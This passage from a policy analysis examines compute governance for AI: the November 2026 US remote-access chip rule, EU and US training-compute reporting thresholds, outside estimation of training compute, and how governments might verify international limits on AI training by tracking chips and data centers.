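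US export law defines knowledge broadly, to include awareness that something is highly probable. The authorities can infer that awareness if a supplier deliberately avoided finding out. BIS also expects data centers, foreign foundries and chip exporters to investigate who owns their customers. But a supplier that asks sensible questions and receives convincing lies may have no "knowledge" in the legal sense, and could then ship the chips without breaking a rule that depends on it.

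Someone has to know four things to apply the rule:

| Fact | Who already knows it | Who has to find it out |
|---|---|---|
| Where the user's ultimate parent company has its headquarters | The user | The data center operator and the chip supplier |
| How much TPP Chinese companies use across linked sites | The operator, for its own sites | The supplier, before the sale |
| Whether the use has changed since the chips arrived | The operator | BIS |
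| Whether the chips are running an exempt type of program | The user | The operator, if it wants to rely on the exemption |

The user may be several contracts away from the supplier. According to a New York Times report summarized alongside The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at the Malaysian company YTL's data center in Johor. A supplier that investigated only YTL and Speedmatrix could have missed Alibaba. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule covers "direct or indirect access", so adding a middleman doesn't make an arrangement legal, but it does make it harder to notice.

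A company with one site can easily add up its TPP. For companies with several sites, the limit applies to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm suggests that such companies consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

Chinese developers could also spread their work over unrelated operators. Suppose a developer rents 750 H100s from each of ten companies. Each company is below the limit and can truthfully tell its suppliers so. If the developer managed to train one model on all 7,500 chips, it could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two and a half months at peak speed. The ten sites might then count as linked, but perhaps only the developer would know. Anyone else would have to combine the customer records of ten competitors to find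 out.

It is also unclear whether BIS adds small customers' computing power together. Its explanation refers to computing power for "an entity" in one sentence and for "companies" in another. If BIS counts ten Chinese start-ups with 100 H100s each as one block of 1,000, an operator would have to investigate the ownership of even its small customers.

At the time of the sale, a supplier can know only what the data center plans to do. If the data center later starts serving Chinese companies above the limit, its owner or operator has to get a licence, whether or not it took part in the original sale. BIS therefore relies on operators to report themselves. Operators that were already serving such customers have until February 17, 2027 to get a licence, or they may face restrictions on future exports. That threat is much more serious for a company that wants more chips than for one that already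 has all it needs.

The fourth fact matters because BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", the programs that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS thinks these don't pose the same threat to national security. But ByteDance, for example, recommends videos and also develops language models, and it could use the same chips for both. The exemption spares some harmless uses, but it makes a rule about customers also depend on what their chips are computing.

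The rule leaves one large gap that better information would not close. In *No Red Flags*, an article from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out that Chinese companies may still build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. The rule applies only to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it does not cover a chip that stays in Virginia. The US government could find out far more about a data center in Virginia than about one in Johor, but a Chinese company using the Virginia data center from abroad would not be breaking this rule.

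### Early effects on Chinese developers

Companies reacted within weeks. According to reports that Nanos and colleagues collected, Dell and Supermicro told customers in Southeast Asia that they could not ship servers already on order. Data center operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects. The cost of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. The Business Times printed that figure beside a headline about Asian data centers seeking American customers to replace Chinese ones.

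BIS can't have learned much from licence applications by then, so private companies were enforcing the rule without the government first finding out who used which chips. They may also have been enforcing it too broadly, harming customers with no Chinese connection. The remote-access limit wasn't the only cause, though. The separate licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries took effect on the same day, and rental prices change for many other reasons.

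The Chinese company Moonshot AI usually releases a major model every six months. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that the company expects this interval to grow to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power. If the release schedule depended only on compute, a doubling of the interval would mean that about half of Moonshot's compute was abroad. That is plausible, since ChinaTalk estimates the share for China as a whole at a little over a third.

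This forecast comes from unnamed people and concerns a complete loss of access, which the rule may not cause. Moonshot was also short of compute before the rule existed. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reported that the company suspended new subscriptions to its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, might have to delay its next flagship model from the end of 2026 to the first quarter of 2027 or later. But part of that possible delay comes from American companies' efforts to stop Chinese developers from training on American models' answers. Separating these causes will take a few more release cycles.

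### What developers have to report

Even when a cloud company knows who its customer is, it may not know how much compute went into a model, because the customer may have used other chips as well. The developer does know, and the European Union and the United States have both tried to get this information by requiring developers to report large training runs.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The 2023 US executive order set its main threshold ten times higher:

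| | EU AI Act | 2023 US executive order |
|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Special threshold | None | 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences |
| When to report | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of knowing that the model will reach it | Continuously, including plans for future training |
| What to report | That the model meets the threshold, and later any serious incidents | Training plans, security measures, who holds the model and the results of safety tests |
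| Computing clusters | No separate duty to report them | Location and total power, above 10²⁰ operations per second |
| Status | These duties began in August 2025 | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |

The US order would have revealed more about hardware than the AI Act does. It covered clusters equivalent to at least about 50,000 H100s at peak 8-bit speed, so the government would have learned where the largest sites were, as well as what companies planned to train. The AI Act requires developers to document the compute they used, but not where they used it.

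The US order covered the development of models, whereas the Act applies to models that companies put on the European market. A company that trains a model and keeps it for its own research may have nothing to report under the Act. This is a serious gap if a government worries about what a model can do inside the company that made it.

A low threshold also gives regulators more models to deal with every year. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes from its own projections that regulators will have to handle many models or keep raising their thresholds. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using a threshold as a first filter. Developers would notify the regulator when they crossed it, and the regulator would use tests and risk assessments to decide whether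 a model needed restrictions. The threshold can be fairly crude under this plan because crossing it leads only to further review.

Both systems rely on developers to report truthfully. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but first it has to discover the breach. It would help if outsiders could estimate a model's training compute themselves.

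### Estimating training compute from outside

For many language models, a simple formula gives the compute used in the main stage of training:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The parameters are the model's internal numbers, and the tokens are those in its training data. Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and about four more when the training program works out how to correct it. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU threshold. (In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only those count.)

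Companies often keep a model's parameter count and number of training tokens secret, so outsiders have to guess them from the model's price, speed or performance, or from the developer's known clusters. Errors in the two guesses multiply, so someone who guesses twice the true number of each will overestimate training compute by a factor of four.

Performance is an especially misleading guide to a model's size when training methods are improving. Z.AI's GLM-5.4 has 750 billion parameters, and the company says it matches models with two to three trillion, according to The Business Times. If so, an outsider who guessed its size from its performance would overestimate it by a factor of 2.7 to 4.

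Outsiders rarely get to check their estimates of how much compute AI developers use. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). He added that public estimates had typically been too high, and attributed most of the recent growth in models' capabilities to better algorithms. Anthropic knows how much compute it used, so its disclosure is much better evidence than any outside estimate.

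The figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. The post argues that the disclosure is bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Another user replied that the statement covers only "most" models, so the largest ones may have used more. That is right, but the outside estimates were still too high for models that people had studied closely.

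A regulator therefore can't treat an impressive model as proof of a large training run. If the United States limited training runs to 10²⁶ operations, a company that released a model as good as the best of 2026 might still have obeyed the limit. The training compute of most 2026 Claude models would not have triggered reporting under the revoked US order, but many of these models may still exceed the EU threshold, depending on how far below 10²⁶ operations they were.

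If outsiders have overestimated the compute behind well-known models, projections of how many models will cross a threshold may also be too high. But Epoch AI warns that its counts may be too low, because developers are less likely to document smaller models publicly. The two errors would need separate corrections.

Regulators could instead use a measure that follows capabilities more closely. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan objects that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Loss is also much harder for an outsider to check. A cloud company can count the hours a customer used its chips, but it needs access to the model to measure its loss.

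### What cloud companies can infer

A cloud company can use its billing records to calculate an upper limit on how much computing a customer could have done on rented chips. For example, 2,000 H100s running at peak 8-bit speed for 90 days can perform only about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, so a customer who rented that many for that long can't have completed a training run of 10²⁶ operations on them.

The same billing records don't show whether the customer performed more than 10²⁵ operations. If it trained with 16-bit numbers at 40% of peak speed, a respectable rate, it performed only about 6 × 10²⁴. It may also have trained twenty small models, or trained nothing and used the chips to answer users' questions for all 90 days. Billing records are therefore much more useful for clearing a customer than for proving that it broke a rule.

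To learn more, the company has to classify the workload, which means working out from the chips' behaviour what kind of job they are doing. Network traffic offers reasonable clues when the customer isn't trying to hide anything, but these are becoming less clear as developers do more reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and a program scores them. The chips may then spend much of a training run generating text, as they do when serving users.

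More direct measurements, such as Kimpson's test of one GPU's electric current, still produce too many false alarms to use on a large cluster. Nobody has shown that a cloud company could classify the work of a customer who uses thousands of chips and is trying to deceive it.

The exemption for recommender systems raises a harder version of the problem. Traditional recommenders spend much of their time looking up entries in very large tables, while language models spend more time on arithmetic, so the two can put different loads on a chip's memory and processors. But some newer recommenders are built much like language models. A customer could also run a real recommender on half its chips and train a language model on the other half. Operators will probably ask customers for a written statement and investigate when something looks odd.

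### Objections from cloud companies and developers

Cloud companies have resisted investigating their customers for the government. In 2024 BIS proposed that American cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers and report those who trained certain large models. i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, objected that the proposal's definition of covered services lacked "a coherent and rational scope". It also argued that the proposal ignored "market realities" about how much companies can learn about their customers.

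The group represents companies that would have paid for these checks, but its second point is good. A company that sells through resellers may have no contact with the final user, as the reported arrangement in Johor shows. The government could require each reseller to identify its own customers and pass the information up the chain. This would cost more and still depend on every reseller being honest, but no company would have to investigate people it had never dealt with.

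Customers may also worry about privacy. A hospital that trains a model on patients' records doesn't want its cloud company to look at them. Neither ownership checks nor counts of chip-hours require anyone to read a customer's data. A threshold near the one in the November 2026 rule would also exempt nearly all individuals and small businesses, because renting 300 B300 chips costs about $19 million a year at the late-November price. Privacy is a bigger concern if small customers are counted together, or if an operator has to find out whether a program really is a recommender.

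Developers have a stronger objection to revealing what they train, because competitors can use a model's total compute to judge how efficient its developer's methods are. A rival who learns only that someone trained a leading model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations still knows that it can be done. A regulator could keep the figures confidential, but a government database of every large training run would be an obvious target for spies.

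Still, companies have published some of this information voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released charts of how pretraining loss has fallen over time. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also reports how the company divides its compute among different kinds of work, and describes a plan to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems. Reporting a few totals to a regulator would therefore not be a big change. But unlike a company with a legal duty to report, one that volunteers information can choose what to reveal and stop at any time.

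Outside assessors can check more than a company is willing to publish. The research organization METR had extensive access to Anthropic when it assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that material had been redacted.

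The same method could work for training runs. An assessor could examine a developer's records and tell the regulator only whether a run had exceeded the limit. The regulator would have to trust the assessor, but could send a second one to check the finding. A rival government would be much harder to satisfy, since Beijing is unlikely to accept an American assessor's word about an American company without seeing the evidence.

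## Unaccounted chips and limits on AI training

Even an assessor trusted by both Washington and Beijing could examine only declared training runs. If the two governments agreed to limit training worldwide, each would also want to know that the other was not using undeclared chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose such a limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* because they fear that AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks would lead to human extinction. They consider anyone building such AI even once to be as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so a single hidden training run could defeat the agreement's purpose.

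### A million chips with no known owner

Koopmanschap and Barten ask whether governments could enforce a limit of this kind, starting from Epoch AI's figures for who owns the world's AI chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to particular companies. Another 1.1 million belong to Chinese companies, which Epoch AI treats as a single group, and about 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of this remainder and would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, but they give no calculation for that estimate.

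They count "chips", but the unit is evidently H100 equivalents (H100e), since Epoch AI puts Google's 5 million H100e at about a quarter of the world's total. The unaccounted million H100e could therefore be as few as 400,000 Nvidia B200s.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese figure. Those chips must still be in the world total, because somebody first bought them from Nvidia. They may make up a large part of the unaccounted-for million, given the median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled by the end of 2025. American officials can't search for them in China. Under an international agreement, Chinese officials would have promised to search, but the United States would want proof that they had done so properly.

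Governments could probably trace more chips than Epoch AI has traced, because they can force sellers to hand over customer records. But the world total is an estimate, and if it is 5% too low, there are another million chips that nobody is looking for.

### How many hidden chips are too many

Whether a million unseen chips matter depends on how many a forbidden run would take:

chips needed = limit ÷ (operations per second × utilization × seconds)

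An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Suppose its owner achieves 40% of that speed and trains for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip then performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations, so a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 32,000 H100s. A million H100s could complete about 30 such runs every 90 days.

Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals that would ban training above a stated size. One sets the limit at 10²⁴ operations, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. The same calculation gives very different tolerances for them:

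| Limit (operations) | H100s needed for a 90-day run | Share of 20.2 million H100e | Runs that a million H100s could do at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 1.6% | 3 |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 0.16% | 31 |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 0.016% | 310 |
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 0.0016% | 3,100 |

To rule out a single 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations by counting alone, governments would have to account for more than 99.8% of the world's AI computing power. One million missing H100-equivalents would be 5% of the total, about thirty times the amount needed for such a run. An owner who could train for a year without getting caught would need only about 7,900 H100s, so the number of chips that can safely go unaccounted for also depends on how quickly inspectors would detect the training.

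These figures are a worst case, because the million chips probably belong to many owners. Koopmanschap and Barten use the million only as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. But someone would need to gather only about 3% of the chips for a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

As algorithms improve, governments can tolerate fewer hidden chips each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three annually. If 10²⁶ operations were the right limit today, governments would have to lower it to about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years to keep out equally capable models. The number of hidden H100s needed to break the limit would then fall from 32,000 to about 1,200. The threefold estimate dates from 2024, and if the true rate is now sixfold a year, the number after three years would be about 150.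 A limit of 10²⁶ may also be too high already, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below it.

Scher and colleagues point out that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so producing new chips does not reduce it, as some people hope it will. A million untracked H100s can do as many runs in a world with 160 million other chips as in a world with 20 million. Hidden chips do wear out, which helps a little. But even if a third failed every year, the 300,000 left after three years could do about 250 runs at the lowered limit, compared with 31 runs at the original one.

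### Finding data centers of different sizes

Governments could also look for the buildings in which hidden chips are running. Koopmanschap and Barten assess how well this would work for sites of four sizes, assuming that nobody is deliberately hiding them:

| H100e at the site | Approximate power | Satellite images | Aircraft and drones | Electricity records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Work | Work | Work |
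| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Work | Work | Partly work |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Fail | Partly work | Partly work |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Access needed | | None | Permission to fly over | Help from electricity companies |

Data centers are identifiable from above mainly by their cooling equipment. A building with 10,000 H100e may cover only about 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large chillers, which few buildings that small have. A site with 1,000 H100e can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container.

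Electricity records become less useful for a similar reason. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, and inspectors could conceivably visit each of these. An estimated 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as the smallest of them.

The evidence for the 10-megawatt boundary is thin. It comes mainly from an image classifier built by Joshua Clymer, which recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four below, a very small sample. Intelligence agencies also have better images and more analysts than a public project. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that smaller sites may be detectable with more effort.

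They are much less optimistic about sites that someone is trying to hide, where they expect all three methods to work only partly at 100,000 H100e and to fail at 10,000. They say they have not studied this case in depth, but they still think hiding 100,000 H100e would be difficult.

Governments can also learn about hidden sites from employees, building permits and sales records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests asking suppliers of other specialized data center equipment, and checking implausible claims about what a company is computing. These sources would be most useful for large sites, which employ more people and buy more equipment.

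Koopmanschap and Barten conclude in *Is a pause enforceable*, a summary of their work, that governments could probably enforce a pause in AI development as long as a forbidden run needed more than about 10,000 H100e and nobody was actively hiding it. By the calculation above, a 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations would drop below that size after about 13 months of threefold annual progress. The conclusion also assumes the run takes place at one site, but a developer might spread it over many smaller ones.

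### Counting chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart therefore want governments to focus on tracking chips from production instead of searching for secret data centers. They doubt that anyone could reliably find a cluster of 5,000 H100s, which uses about 6 megawatts. Chips are also closer to what an agreement would regulate. More than 80% of data center electricity at the time went to non-AI work, and some data centers run classified government networks that no country would want foreigners to inspect. By contrast, fewer than 20 factories were needed to make AI chips.

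Counting chips from the factory lets inspectors estimate how many they have not seen, which they can't do by inspecting declared sites alone. They subtract the chips they have located and those they know to be destroyed from the number ever made. The difference is the most that could be missing, though it doesn't show where those chips are.

The subtraction should work well for new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if every new chip goes from the factory to a monitored site, governments need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. They think nobody could secretly build a factory for leading AI chips in the next few years.

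Chip accounting works less well for chips that already exist, since their owners had no duty to record what became of them. Suppose owners have thrown away 1% of all computing power ever sold and kept no proof. Inspectors would find about 200,000 H100 equivalents missing, enough for six training runs of 10²⁶ operations each, and couldn't tell whether anyone was hiding them. Scher and colleagues would prevent this for later chips by counting every broken chip as working until officials had certified its destruction.

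Scher and Thiergart also recommend monitoring data center construction, which they think might be enough for domestic regulation, where the government can compel owners to cooperate. They prefer counting chips mainly for agreements between rivals.

### Registering clusters of more than 16 H100s

Scher and colleagues have drafted a complete agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. The coalition's inspectors would have to approve and monitor any run above 10²². Developers could use up to 10²³ operations to modify models that existed before the agreement. Governments would have 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and move it to a declared site, unless it was already at one. They would then update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

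Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private individuals would have to register. Scher and colleagues chose the number partly because such a small cluster would take so long to break the ban. They expect governments to find the largest clusters first, and the timetable roughly matches how fast each size could complete a forbidden run:

| H100s in the cluster | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations | Target for finding such clusters |
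|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

(They assume 8-bit numbers and 50% of peak speed, so their chips work about two and a half times as fast as those in the earlier calculation.)

The plan for the smallest clusters is the least convincing part. The legal deadline for registering them is 120 days, but the timetable allows two years for finding them all. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may become quite difficult to find. They would rely on compulsory reporting, sales records, informants and payments to owners who hand over their chips. Those methods might work well on a university that forgot to register its chips, but a government secretly keeping a few hundred chips would be much harder to catch because it would control most of the officials searching for them.

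A limit on the size of each cluster also does little if many small clusters can train one model together. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Scher and his colleagues work, found that the draft hadn't dealt with this possibility well enough. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) therefore extended registration to clusters that have more memory than 16 H100s, even if they are slower. MIRI estimates that this nearly doubles the cost of an illegal run on unregistered clusters and requires five times as many sites.

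### Whether governments need to find nearly every chip

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, thinks an agreement could survive with a fair number of chips missing. In its Plan A, the United States and China move their chips into data centers that both can audit and let AI development continue there at an agreed pace. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the project, the group estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

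If the world has 20.2 million H100e, 1.5% is about 300,000. That is enough for nine runs of 10²⁶ operations every 90 days, so Plan A tolerates a hidden stock that would make a strict limit of 10²⁶ operations meaningless. The two sides disagree mainly about what would count as failure, and less about how many chips governments could find. Scher and colleagues think one sufficiently large hidden run could be a catastrophe. The AI Futures Project worries about a hidden project that overtakes everyone else. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing a podcast about the plan, report the view that such a project could not keep pace with the open ones.

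That argument depends on the open projects continuing to advance. If everyone else had stopped, a hidden project would not need to keep pace with anyone and could work towards a dangerous model for as long as it stayed secret. The same 300,000 H100e would therefore be a greater threat to a complete halt than to Plan A.

The estimate of more than a decade is also uncertain. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the planners call their model of secret projects a best guess and say that many on their team had different intuitions. The estimate relies heavily on the assumption that a project with little compute progresses slowly. If better algorithms account for most recent gains, as Anthropic's chief science officer believes, a small project with excellent researchers might move faster than the model predicts.

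Supporters of both plans expect secret projects to be exposed. MIRI argues that an illegal run on small clusters would need tens of thousands of sites, and that the organizers could never be sure every visiting technician would keep quiet. This is a good reason to expect an enormous operation to be exposed, but a weaker one for a few hundred chips at one site, which a handful of people could look after.

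The risk of exposure also discourages long projects much more than short ones. A secret project with a 30% chance of discovery each year would have a 97% chance of being discovered over ten years, but only about an 8% chance over a 90-day training run. Governments can therefore miss many chips and wait for somebody to talk if real harm takes a decade of work, but not if it takes only one run.

Scher and colleagues have another reason for wanting a nearly complete count. Even if nobody cheated, the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips, so an agreement that relied on owners to report their chips might collapse. Countries would also need information if they instead held back AI development by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Barnett and Scher conclude that this arrangement would be stable only if countries could see a great deal of what those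 projects were doing.

But each additional check may expose strategically valuable information, according to an article in War on the Rocks, a defense publication. If the two sides limit checks to protect their secrets, some doubt remains, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use it to demand more checks. Raising the share of chips accounted for from 98.5% to 99.8% would mean searching many more small sites, including some that belong to armies and intelligence services.

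Even a nearly complete count of chips would eventually not be enough, because better algorithms would let developers train dangerous models on the few chips left uncounted. *Introducing Plan A* says that agreements between rivals that don't trust each other become impossible once somebody can train a dangerous model on the kind of hardware a university might own. The AI Futures Project therefore wants governments to achieve what they need from the agreement within a decade or two. Scher and colleagues would instead slow algorithmic progress by banning some AI research. To enforce that ban, governments would have to track people as well as chips, since between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands of researchers have the necessary skills.
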